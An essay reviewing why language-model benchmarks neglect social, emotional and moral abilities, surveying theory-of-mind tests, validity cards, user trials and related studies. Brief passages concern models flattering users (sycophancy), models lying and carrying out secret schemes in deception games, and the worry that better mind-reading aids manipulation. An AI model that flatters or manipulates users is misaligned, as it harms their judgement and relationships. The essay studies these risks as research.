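*BenCSSmark* (Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks direct progress as well as measure it. Scores affect whether people take a new model seriously and whether it sells, so developers and researchers work on whatever raises the scores. Nobody optimises models for tasks outside the benchmarks or knows how well models do on them.

Chatelain and colleagues focus on the work of social scientists, such as detecting whether a newspaper article presents taxes as an unfair burden on the wealthy. This work differs from advising a daughter, but the two subjects have similar problems with scoring and prestige. Chatelain and colleagues say that, within social topics, language researchers concentrate on sentiment analysis, hate speech, misinformation and stance detection (working out which side a text takes), largely because these have clear commercial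 uses that attract funding.

Hate speech is hard to score because people often disagree about whether a comment is hateful, and the answer depends on language and context. Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic comments, gives German text systematically higher toxicity scores than comparable English text. Yet hate speech is one of the best-developed subjects in the field, presumably because every large social media company needs to moderate its comments, whereas few companies need a program that can track people's false beliefs. Funding fits both cases better than ease of scoring does, although Chatelain and colleagues assert the link to funding without measuring it.

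Companies contributed to nearly half the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review, with 186 papers written jointly with universities and another 33 by companies alone. But the review does not compare the topics that company and university authors choose. Another problem with the commercial explanation is that advice and companionship are now products too. If money decides what researchers study, tests of these skills should be multiplying, unless companies run them privately.

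The complaint about benchmarks is older than language models. In 1992 Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, objected that researchers were using a standard collection of datasets from Irvine, California, to report percentage accuracy "without regard to performance on a larger external task". *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) quotes him, and adds that the collection drew too much effort into classification and regression (sorting things into categories and predicting numbers) and away from other problems. These are the judgements of well-placed insiders. Testing them properly would mean counting the papers on a topic before and after someone releases a popular benchmark for it, and comparing the change with similar topics that never got one.

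The qualities researchers say they value are easier to measure than social, emotional and moral capabilities. A team read 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 for *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a doctoral thesis, and noted which values each paper appealed to. Two people annotated 40% of the papers and agreed reasonably well (kappa = 0.61). *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers. The essay describes a feedback loop in which this emphasis on performance influences what other researchers study next.

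Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) reported similar findings in a larger study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for wording that signals ten values, including performance, novelty, fairness and effects on society. Abstracts in AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Those in human-computer interaction and other interdisciplinary fields were less likely than those in traditional fields to stress novelty and efficiency, and more likely to mention openness.

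Both studies predate most research on chatbots, and neither explains why researchers choose one subject over another. A researcher who cares only about performance could just as well pursue the top score on EmoBench as on a mathematics test. Researchers' focus on performance explains why topics without a respected benchmark get less attention, but not why such benchmarks developed for mathematics rather than emotion.

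### Research published elsewhere

The shortage may be smaller than it looks, because both of the main counts leave out the psychology, anthropology and philosophy journals where experts on beliefs, feelings, customs and morals publish. They also leave out LREC, the conference on language resources where *BenCSSmark* appeared.

There is certainly more research outside the four conferences that Fang and colleagues covered. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) searched four databases for systems that use a language model to interpret faces, voices, gestures and other non-verbal signals. It started with 1,350 papers, 951 of them from the database of the engineering body IEEE, and kept 176. That is a lot for one topic, even allowing for looser criteria, since the four conferences produced at most 471 papers on all four social capabilities.

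The extra papers contain few of the missing tests, though. All the systems perceived social signals and 95% reasoned about them, but only 41.8% engaged in any social interaction. Most researchers evaluated them on static benchmarks, and few used assessments centred on the people involved. Liu and colleagues coded 15 papers by hand and used a language model for the others, so the percentages may not be exact. Still, engineers who publish elsewhere seem to test their systems in much the same way as those who publish at the big AI conferences.

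There is no comparable count for psychology itself. Any such count would need to separate two kinds of research, which *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) distinguishes. Many psychologists use language models as tools, to sort interview transcripts or write material for experiments, which reveals little about the models' own social abilities. Others study the models themselves, but according to the paper, studies that claim to measure a model's theory of mind or moral reasoning do not establish that their measurements are sound. Even a large psychological literature on language models could therefore leave much of the gap open.

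Social scientists also tend not to produce benchmarks. Chatelain and colleagues note that these disciplines never relied on benchmarks to accumulate knowledge, and *The potential of benchmark challenges in the social sciences* (2024) was still arguing for them. A typical study has its own categories. One researcher studying how citizens write to politicians needed to distinguish hateful, merely critical and supportive messages. No existing tool did this, so she built her own. Her categories suit her question, but a developer looking for a standard test would probably never come across them.

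A shortage of data is only part of the problem, because many datasets already exist. Chatelain and colleagues cite a 2024 project that collected 480 datasets related to social intelligence, covering subjects such as sarcasm and blame. They had planned to publish their own 27 datasets, but some contain copyrighted newspaper text and others may identify private people, so the collection remains closed for now. Real conversations between mothers and daughters would be even harder to share.

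### What human judgement costs

When no program can mark the answers, people must be paid to do it. The cost of comparing models with humans may not be what holds social tests back, since only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed made such a comparison, and the rest still reached leading conferences. Social tests need people before any such comparison, to decide which answers are right.

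In 14 of the 27 datasets in *BenCSSmark*, one person did all the labelling. For one of these, an expert labelled 28,215 sentences from French party manifestos. Using one labeller is cheap, but it doesn't show whether a second expert would agree. Other datasets used more people. Four research assistants labelled 900 paragraphs in each of three datasets on persuasion, and 28 experts labelled 2,500 paragraphs of radio and television transcripts by theme. All of the text is in French, so covering the same range in ten languages would require ten such groups of labellers.

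Having people rate the answers in a single test need not cost much. In Jeripity Venkata's study, two language models rated 840 pieces of advice for users from ten countries. If five people from the user's own country had rated each piece instead, at three minutes per rating and $15 an hour, the work would have taken 210 hours and the raters' pay would have been $3,150. Recruiting the raters would be inconvenient, and each new model would need new ratings, but many university groups could afford the expense.

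Having people rate a million training attempts once each, at the same three minutes per rating, would take 50,000 hours and cost $750,000. A large company could pay that. The delay is probably a bigger problem than the price, because reinforcement learning needs ratings while training is under way, and a program can check an equation in a fraction of a second. Expense and delay are therefore a weak explanation for why so few social tests exist, but a better one for why developers train so much more on mathematics and code.

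LLM judges have faults, but they score open-ended answers cheaply. If scoring difficulties and cost were the main reasons social capabilities are studied less, the share of papers on them should have risen as LLM judges came into wide use. If prestige and funding matter more, the share should have barely changed. Fang and colleagues could check this with a yearly count of the papers they have already labelled, which cover 2023 to 2025.

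## Four views of what the gap means

Researchers can accept these counts and still disagree about what to do. Some want more tests. Others think many existing tests don't measure the abilities they are named after, so adding similar ones does harm. Another possibility is that social skill rises with general capability and hardly needs its own tests. Some would rather measure how models affect people than what models can do.

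### Build the missing tests

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for more tests as part of a plan to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match the full range of human cognitive abilities. They claim that people rely on ten broad faculties, and that a system with a serious weakness in any one of them will probably fail at some real tasks most people can do. Finding such a weakness requires a suitable test. Useful tests exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but there are large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so researchers need to build tests for those.

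Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the eight. Social cognition covers reading cues such as tone of voice, theory of mind, and social skills such as cooperation and negotiation.

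This only partly matches the four social capabilities. Understanding other people's emotions comes under theory of mind, and knowledge of cultures comes under memory. Moral reasoning has no entry. The framework treats a system's alignment with human values as a propensity, and leaves propensities to other work. DeepMind could fill every gap in its list and still have no test of whether a model notices that the daughter may owe her mother an apology.

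The team proposes to measure each faculty in three stages:

1. The system attempts a broad set of tasks. Each task should isolate one ability, and the set should vary in difficulty and format. The questions should stay private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people attempt the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. They should be a demographically representative group of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
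3. The researchers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that beats 620 out of 1,000 people on social cognition is at the 62nd percentile. The ten percentiles together form its "cognitive profile".

Comparing models with ordinary adults is an improvement on most benchmarks, which have no human comparison, but it works less well where people disagree about the answers. Calculating a percentile requires a right answer as well as a sample of people, and a Dutch panel and a Korean panel might well write different answer keys for a question about apologising to one's mother by text. The same model could then score above most people on one key and below most on the other.

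Burnell and colleagues also concede that researchers still need to show how the faculties relate to performance in real use. They argue from theory that it is reasonable to expect a system with poor social understanding to do badly in complicated dealings with people, and they call their list of ten faculties a hypothesis.

To get the tests built, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest in March 2026 with Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. It offered $200,000 for new benchmarks in the five areas where they judged the gap largest, which were the four above and executive functions. The best two entries in each area would win $10,000 each, and the best four overall would win $25,000 each, so only $20,000 was guaranteed to go to social cognition. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer, the contest was open because outsiders can bring knowledge a lab lacks. This seems especially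 true of social tests, since counsellors and anthropologists know things that programmers don't. But entrants had only a month, which is very little time to recruit a representative sample of adults.

Two of the winning entries are about other faculties. One grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the marketing site nocode.tech. The piece also repeats complaints from an online forum that an AI had written another winner, but offers no other evidence.

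More is known about Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, because zxsimon, one of its two makers, described it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. The benchmark consists of simple games. In one set, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes midway. A Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. The researcher infers what a model thinks from its moves instead of asking it. This approach would suit social tests too. For example, a theory-of-mind game could reward a player for acting on an opponent's false belief.

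But zxsimon also says that a good benchmark should either closely match real use or give stable results when the prompt and context change, and that Turn Bench does neither. Although Turn Bench was a winning entry, the only human comparison in the post is five people, who found the games trivial. This falls far short of the sample DeepMind asks for.

### What a test's name promises

*Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the worry that a test can appear to fill a gap in testing while measuring little. It argues that abilities such as empathy have several parts, and that a typical test exercises only one or two but is named after the whole ability. The test's makers rarely say which theory of the ability they have in mind, so readers take a high score as evidence of the whole ability. When someone discovers a failure, researchers write another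 narrow test to cover it, and nobody can combine the accumulated results. More tests made in this way would strengthen what the paper calls a "validity illusion".

Psychologists distinguish empathic concern, which is wanting to help someone, from personal distress, which is becoming upset oneself. Suppose one model answers the daughter calmly and helps her write to her mother, while another writes that the silence is heartbreaking and that it can hardly bear to read about it. Both would get full marks on a test that only measures whether they recognised that she was sad.

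As a remedy, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues propose publishing a short form with each benchmark. They filled in several for existing tests, including one for EmpatheticDialogues, a 2019 collection of conversations about personal situations.

| Part of the card | What the benchmark's makers should state | The card for EmpatheticDialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Which account of the ability they adopt, and what parts it has | Appraisal theory of empathy: judging the other person's situation, sharing their feeling, compassion |
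| Components exercised | Which of those parts the task uses | Judging the situation and compassion |
| Task | What the model has to do, within what limits, and how it earns marks | Reply to a speaker whose story is based on one of 32 emotions, without being told which; scored by similarity to reference replies and by human ratings |
| Inference and limitations | What a good score is evidence of, and where that evidence stops | Evidence of cognitive empathy (understanding feelings); no overlapping emotions, tone of voice or long situations; possible cultural bias among the online workers who wrote the dialogues |

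The card makes it easy to see that sharing the other person's feeling is missing. It also reveals a problem with automatic similarity measures such as BLEU, which count the words and short phrases that a reply has in common with a reference reply. If the reference says how sorry the listener is, a reply that asks the daughter what the argument was about will share few words with it and score lower, though it may be better. Human ratings can correct for this if readers look at them.

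The makers of EmpatheticDialogues hadn't named the theory in the first row, so Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues chose the one that seemed closest. This is a weakness, because with a different theory, different parts would be missing. The rows are also slightly inconsistent, since compassion is among the components exercised but the last row claims evidence only of understanding. The team accepts that two people may fill in the same card differently, and considers this useful because it reveals their disagreement.

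The card's reasoning comes from Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, who held that validity is a property of the argument from a score to a conclusion, not of the test itself. The argument has three steps. The marks must reflect the quality of the replies, the sampled conversations must represent a wider set of similar ones, and success on that wider set must predict behaviour outside the test. A charity that puts a chatbot on its helpline relies on the last step.

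Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues give the example of Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorder Association withdrew in May 2023 after it gave vulnerable users advice about weight loss and calorie deficits. The case shows how badly such a system can fail, but it doesn't show that a good benchmark score misled anyone, because the paper reports no scores for Tessa. The team also didn't test whether people who see a card draw narrower conclusions from a score than people who don't.

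There is better evidence that new tests often resemble old ones. *AwarenessBench* (2026) draws its 156 theory-of-mind questions from two earlier collections, one of them the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. *ZenGen* (2026), a project to improve models' social reasoning, tests them on five sets with a total of 22,893 questions. Four of the sets, with 19,412 questions, are entirely multiple choice. Chen and colleagues' benchmark accounts for 5,720 of these, apparently because each question counts once in English and once in Chinese. The fifth set, which the *ZenGen* team made itself, adds some open questions and covers 71 kinds of task.

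Researchers disagree about what to do with the old tests. A speaker at ToM4AI, a workshop on theory of mind in AI, called for abandoning inadequate ones, according to ToM4AI's *Workshop Summary*. He argued that the core of theory of mind is a trait that an individual shows across different contexts, so a single set of stories can hardly capture it. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues would instead keep existing benchmarks and scores but restrict what people may conclude from them.

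### If social skill comes with general capability

Developers might need neither more social tests nor better ones if they could predict a model's social skill from its other scores. The argument for this is set out here as an inference from test results, not as the declared position of a particular author:

1. As models improve, their scores on very different kinds of test tend to rise together.
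2. Social tasks in text depend on comprehension, knowledge and reasoning, which general tests already measure.
3. General scores therefore predict most of the differences in social skill between one model and another.
4. A test is worth its cost only if the result could change a decision, and a result that everyone could have predicted changes nothing.

If all this is right, dedicated social tests add little, and researchers are sensible to write few papers on them.

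Burnell and colleagues, who want more social tests, give the second premise some support. They describe social cognition as a composite of more basic faculties, so one would expect it to improve as those faculties do. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, offers evidence for the first premise. It scores models on ten equally weighted domains taken from a well-established theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%.

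However, Hendrycks and colleagues stress how uneven the results are. Models were strong in areas that depend on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories. A total score can also hide a complete failure, since a system would get 57% with zero in one domain and an average of about 63% in the other nine. Social skill could lag as far behind knowledge as memory does.

Inferring a composite faculty from the basic ones is also doubtful. Burnell and colleagues want separate tests of the composites because a system may have the necessary basic faculties and still combine them badly. The models described earlier, which work out a user's culture but then ignore it when they answer, do something similar.

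Even if general and social scores were strongly correlated, models with similar general scores could still differ socially in important ways. With a correlation of 0.9, general scores would account for 81% of the variation in social scores (0.9 squared), leaving 19% unexplained. That 19% could be noise, or it could reflect differences such as whether a model tells the daughter that she may have been unfair or that she was right.

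### Watching what happens to the user

The arguments so far are all about how to measure or predict the model's abilities. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues for measuring what happens to the people who use it. According to the paper, harm and benefit arise between a person and a model, often over many exchanges, and depend on what the person believes, asks and does next. A fixed set of questions leaves that person out, so measuring harm and benefit requires studying people as they use the model. The paper calls these studies human interaction evaluations.

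In this framework, researchers first choose the harm that concerns them, then describe who uses the model and for what, and then decide what to measure. Its two worked examples are relying too much on a model and being persuaded by one. For the daughter, a study might record whether she sent the message, whether she and her mother were speaking a month later, and whether she took the next quarrel back to the chatbot instead of to a friend.

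Anthropic's figures on sycophancy provide only partial evidence, because they measure what Claude did with actual users but not what happened to those users afterward. For example, if Claude wrongly agreed with a daughter, she may have ignored it and phoned her mother anyway.

Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They write that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system in the setting where it will be used, which they consider essential before deployment. In their view, these trials inform the decision to deploy, and cognitive tests help explain failures. If the daughter's quarrel gets worse, a trial alone can't show whether the model misread the mother or understood her and flattered the daughter anyway, and those two faults would need different fixes.

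The main drawback of studying users is how many people it takes. Suppose that one model's advice eases a quarrel for 50% of users and another's for 60%. A trial would need about 385 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Each person would need to have a real quarrel and be willing to report back. A developer can run a multiple-choice test in minutes on every new version, whereas a trial with a month of follow-up may finish after the company has replaced the model. Ibrahim and colleagues recognise the problems of cost, repeatability and unrepresentative samples and recommend ways to deal with them, but I doubt any recommendation can make such a trial fast enough to run on every version.

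### Better at reading minds, better at manipulating

A possible objection to building more tests is that a model that understands people better may also be better at manipulating them. A con artist, for example, has to keep track of the false beliefs they create in order to exploit them. If benchmarks steer development, as Chatelain and colleagues argue, a popular theory-of-mind benchmark could lead developers to build models that are better at manipulation.

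The framework from Burnell and colleagues lists persuasion and deception among the social skills, with a note that either could be harmful depending on the context. Other things being equal, a system that deceives better than most adults would therefore score higher on social cognition and appear closer to AGI.

The usual reply to such worries is that they are a reason to test models. Models learn from human writing, which is full of persuasion and deceit, and they may acquire these skills whether or not anyone tests for them. If a model does become manipulative, a developer that hasn't tested for it will find out later than one that has.

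This reply is convincing for private tests that a developer runs before release. It is weaker for public benchmarks with answer keys, because anyone can train a model on them, so measuring the skill does help to spread it. Keeping the questions private, as Burnell and colleagues want for other reasons, solves much of this problem.

A test of ability also doesn't distinguish good uses of the skill from bad ones. A model that detects the daughter's guilt can use it to help her write a warmer message, or to keep her talking by reminding her how much she has to feel guilty about. Its theory-of-mind score is the same either way, so the objection strengthens the case for studying conduct and effects alongside ability.

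### Facts that would decide it

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that researchers could find out. One is whether models with equal scores in mathematics and coding differ widely in how well they understand people. If they do, dedicated social tests provide information that nothing else provides. If they hardly differ, a few occasional checks would be enough.

Another question is how much convergent validity the existing tests have. If empathy benchmarks with different formats rank models similarly, the missing components matter less than Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues fear, at least for comparing models. If the rankings conflict, another benchmark of the same kind would mostly give developers another chance to pick a favourable score.

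The most important question is whether scores predict how users fare. If they do, cheap tests can replace most trials with people. Otherwise, a developer could double its model's score without improving anyone's life, and only studies of users and of how the model behaves would reveal this. Benchmarks alone can't settle the question, so at least some of those expensive trials are necessary, even for someone who hopes to replace them.

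Several of the positions are compatible. New tests can come with a Theory Trace Card from the start, and Burnell and colleagues already ask for tasks that isolate the ability being tested and for an honest account of uncertainty. Trials with users can run alongside both. The positions compete mostly for money and researchers, which matters in a field this small. Building many new ability tests conflicts directly with relying on general capability to predict the results. But someone who trusts general capability could want to study users too, because a model clever enough to understand the mother may have learned that people prefer to hear they were right.

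## Whether theory-of-mind tests measure theory of mind

In the Sally-Anne test, the best-known false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look first when she comes back.

Someone who reasons about Sally's mind reaches the answer in four steps:

1. The marble is now in the box.
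2. Sally saw it go into the basket and did not see Anne move it.
3. She therefore believes it is still in the basket.
4. People look for things where they believe them to be, so she will look in the basket.

A model can also pass the Sally-Anne test without reasoning about what Sally believes. The story and its answer are all over the internet, and the rule "name the first hiding place" works on nearly every version. To find out whether a model is reasoning or following a rule, researchers change a detail that affects the character's belief and leave the rest of the story alone.

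| Change to the story | What the character now believes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The basket and the box are made of clear plastic | Sally can see the marble in the box | Box |
| Anne phones Sally to say that she has moved the marble | Sally knows about the move | Box |
| The question asks where Anne will look | Anne moved the marble herself | Box |

A model that follows the rule will answer "basket" all three times.

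### The first claims and the replies

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave language models 40 false-belief tasks. Half resembled the Sally-Anne test, and half used a container with a misleading label. The November 2022 version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of the tasks. Kosinski wrote that theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged" in language models. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the bold claims that set off the debate.

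Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks. One of his stories has a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". In the ordinary version, Sam can't see inside, so she reads the label and expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it held chocolate, even though she could see the popcorn. It also failed when the story said that Sam couldn't read the label. Ullman argued that mistakes like these should count for more than a high average score, because a person who understood the story would not make them.

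Kosinski tightened the test before publishing it in 2024. To solve a task, a model now had to get eight stories right: the false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and all four again with the places or contents swapped. The same version of GPT-3.5 fell from 93% to 20%, so most of its original score had depended on the more lenient test. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks under the stricter rule, about as many as six-year-old children.

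Also in 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2 with 1,907 people on questions about false beliefs, irony, hints, misleading remarks and faux pas. GPT-4 matched or beat people on everything except faux pas. In a faux pas story, a guest might call a painting ugly without knowing that the host painted it, and the model has to say whether the guest knew. GPT-4 tended to reply that there wasn't enough information to tell, but it answered correctly when asked whether the guest was more likely to have known or not. LLaMA2 beat people on faux pas, but further tests suggested that it understood the stories less well than GPT-4 and scored higher because it tended to assume ignorance, which is the right answer in every faux pas story.

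*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models which reason at length before answering perform better when the tasks are altered. This weakens Ullman's results as evidence against current models, but his method remains a good way to test them.

### What a suite of tests covers

*ToMBench* (2024), a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has eight tasks. Besides false beliefs, they cover unexpected emotional reactions, what "some" implies about "all", persuasion, ambiguous situations, hints, strange behaviour such as joking or lying, and faux pas. After writing these tasks, the team found that they covered 19 abilities and added questions for 12 more, bringing the total to 31.

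The coverage is uneven. Of the 2,470 questions in the eight tasks, 600 test false beliefs and 100 test persuasion. The 12 added abilities are tested by 390 questions, an average of about 32 each, so a single wrong answer can change the score for one of them by three points or more.

ToMBench also stops at second-order beliefs. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" describes a first-order belief, and "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" describes a second-order one. Higher orders matter in bluffing and negotiation, where I may care what you think I think you know. The HI-TOM benchmark goes up to the fourth order, although few conversations require that many levels.

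A bigger omission is interaction. The model reads about strangers and answers a question about them, and its answer doesn't affect what happens next. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 21 papers on machine theory of mind, of which 12 made the model a passive observer and only three made it an active participant. A model helping the daughter write to her mother is an active participant, because it has to ask questions and its draft will change what the mother believes.

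Story tests also specify whose mind the model should think about. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory of mind into two steps, deciding whether and how deeply to use it, and then making the right inference. A question such as "What does Sally believe?" removes the first step. The daughter only asks for a draft, so the model has to realise for itself that her mother may have misunderstood the silence too.

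### Scores on newer tests

SoMBench, the *ZenGen* team's test, is meant to cover much more. It has 284 scenarios and 3,481 questions on 71 kinds of task, grouped under understanding minds, dealing with people, and social norms. Each scenario comes with several question formats. Some scenarios are told in the first person, so the model has to rely only on what the narrator could know.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the 20 models, at 72.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 69.4% and GPT-5.5 69.1%. The small open model Qwen3-8B scored lowest, at 42.7%. Scores on individual tasks varied widely.

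| SoMBench task | Average of 20 models | Best score | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an action from beliefs and desires | 45.0% | 52.2% (GPT-5.4) | 15.2 points |
| Judging how sure someone is of a belief | 46.2% | 67.4% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 47.8 points |
| Tracking what two people think about each other | 53.0% | 78.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 50.0 points |
| Noticing what a remark takes for granted | 43.6% | 58.8% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 31.4 points |
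| Recognising a social norm | 52.3% | 69.6% (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4) | 39.1 points |
| Detecting a broken norm | 54.9% | 72.0% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 40.0 points |

The lowest average was 41.2%, for spotting beliefs that don't fit together. Predicting how a conflict would escalate, which matters when someone asks a model about a family quarrel, averaged 44.2%.

Claude's score of 72% partly reflects how the questions were chosen, so it does not mean that Claude misreads 28% of social situations. Just over half the questions are rewritten versions of earlier ones, and the team preferred rewrites that models got wrong. This keeps the test difficult, but it also lowers scores. It tends to collect faulty questions too, because a good model will fail a question if the answer key is wrong. Fifteen students with a background in psychology checked the questions, and about 13% needed correcting or discarding.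 The team gives no human score for comparison, so nobody can tell whether 72% is poor or excellent.

The rankings on single tasks mean even less. The scores for predicting an action are consistent with a set of 46 questions, which would mean GPT-5.4 (52.2%) got only two more right than Claude Opus 4.8 (47.8%). For a model that gets half of 46 questions right, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so a 15-point spread among 20 models could easily be chance, but the 50-point gaps are too large for chance to explain.

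Scores also depend on the question format. The team reports that models averaged 94.5% when they had to pick one answer and 55.6% when they had to pick all that applied. These averages can't be exactly right, because combined with those for the other two formats they imply an overall average of 68.6%, while the models' total scores put it at 60.6% at most. An error of that size would still leave a large difference between the formats. A model that can pick the most likely reason for the mother's silence may not be able to pick out all the reasons worth considering.

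In FANToM, a 2023 test, people join and leave a conversation, and the model has to keep track of who heard what. The strictest score gives credit only if the model correctly answers every belief question about a piece of information, in every question format. On this score, GPT-4 got 12.3 in the original study and graduate students got 87.5. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a rerun with newer models, in which GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60.

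The rerun used only 174 of the 870 question sets, and a language model marked the answers, so the comparison with the students is only approximate. The margin of error for GPT-5.5 is about seven points, too small to explain the 20-point gap. Some of its errors resembled GPT-4's errors on faux pas, in that it did not credit someone with knowing something without explicit confirmation. Claude Opus 4.8 made a different error by crediting a latecomer with knowledge of a story told before he arrived.

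At least one answer marked wrong looks reasonable, though. In one chat, Collin explains a family tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves and Nina arrives, but Collin greets Nina as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin thinks Nina hasn't heard about the tradition. The model's answer was that he thinks she has, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

### Using an inference

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models use what they infer about a character's knowledge. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour and walks to the till. The model is asked whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether paying would be reasonable. The second and third answers follow from the first. Most models correctly inferred what characters knew, but they often failed to predict what the characters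 would do, and were even worse at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable.

Similar failures occur when the model itself has to act. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers, and the fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 could explain this solution when asked but did not take turns when it played, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

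*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) uses household and scheduling tasks in which the participants know different things. It checks separately whether a model infers the others' beliefs from the evidence, whether it uses those beliefs in its plan, and whether the plan works. Across six model set-ups, the three results did not always match. Models sometimes failed the task despite inferring the beliefs correctly, and sometimes succeeded without doing so. Each set-up was run only once, so the size of these differences is uncertain, but the study gives a clear reason not to use task success as a measure of belief inference, or the reverse.

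Games against an opponent test theory of mind more continuously. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and 67 people played 150 rounds as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that took into account how the player would react to its choices. Some models also played with an instruction to predict the employer's move before choosing their own.

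| Model | Average points per round, ordinary prompt | With prediction first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

On average, people scored between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with predictions, and did not differ significantly from either. The second game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. GPT-5 did better than people, but it could reason for longer than the three seconds they had for each move.

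Gemini's score rose by more than half although its predictions were worse than a coin toss, so it can't have improved by reading its opponent well. The groups of models and people that changed their choice more often also earned more, and switching more may be enough to make a player harder to exploit. A live game needs the same scrutiny as a story test, because a player can score points without understanding the opponent. Sohail and colleagues address this by fitting mathematical models of different strategies to each player's choices. People's choices best matched a strategy that considers how the opponent will react.

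Games that involve lying also require conversation. *AVCORP* (2026) uses Avalon, in which three good players try to identify two evil ones in up to five rounds. In one example, the investigator suspects a player and infers that this player expects vagueness to delay an accusation, which is a belief about other people's beliefs. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had current models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a larger game of the same type. Models carried out secret schemes together, and opposing teams exposed such schemes by reasoning, but the models' long-term strategy was limited. These games demand far more than answering "basket" to a false-belief question, but they have fixed roles and known aims, and everyone expects lies.

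### One understanding or many habits

A person who understands Sally can predict that she will look in the basket if she thinks the marble is there, and can infer that she must have learned about the move if she goes straight to the box. Psychologists call this general grasp of how beliefs and desires produce actions a causal model.

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), researchers at Yale tested whether GPT-4o had a causal model of how beliefs and actions are related, even if it differed from a human one. They reasoned that any such causal model should give matching answers to two tasks with the same underlying logic, and that its predictions of actions from beliefs should agree with its inferences about beliefs from actions. GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one, and its predictions often conflicted with its inferences.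 The researchers concluded that its social skill did not come from a general, consistent theory of mind.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the same internal mechanisms to infer mental states and to interpret implied meaning, as when "it's cold in here" is a request to close the window. They found signs that they do. Across 48 open models, scores on the two abilities correlated at 0.68, so each accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted scores on implied meaning better than general language scores did.

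The team then used a method from brain research to study the models' internal units. They gave each model stories that require thinking about someone's mind and matched stories that don't, and recorded which units responded more strongly to the first kind. They experimented on those units to test whether the units contribute to both abilities. They describe the results as "suggestive evidence" for shared mechanisms.

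The two studies are compatible, because a model could use the same units for hints and beliefs and still use them inconsistently. Neither result settles what the best current models do, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the largest model in the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues has 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Repeating the Yale test on the best current models would be more informative than writing another set of stories, because a consistency test is harder to pass by memorising answers.

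### Tests made for children

When a four-year-old passes the Sally-Anne test, a psychologist can assume that the child hasn't read about it, and already knows a good deal about what else children of that age can do. Researchers testing a language model have neither advantage, because the model may have been trained on the test and may pass it while failing tasks that any child who passes would find easy.

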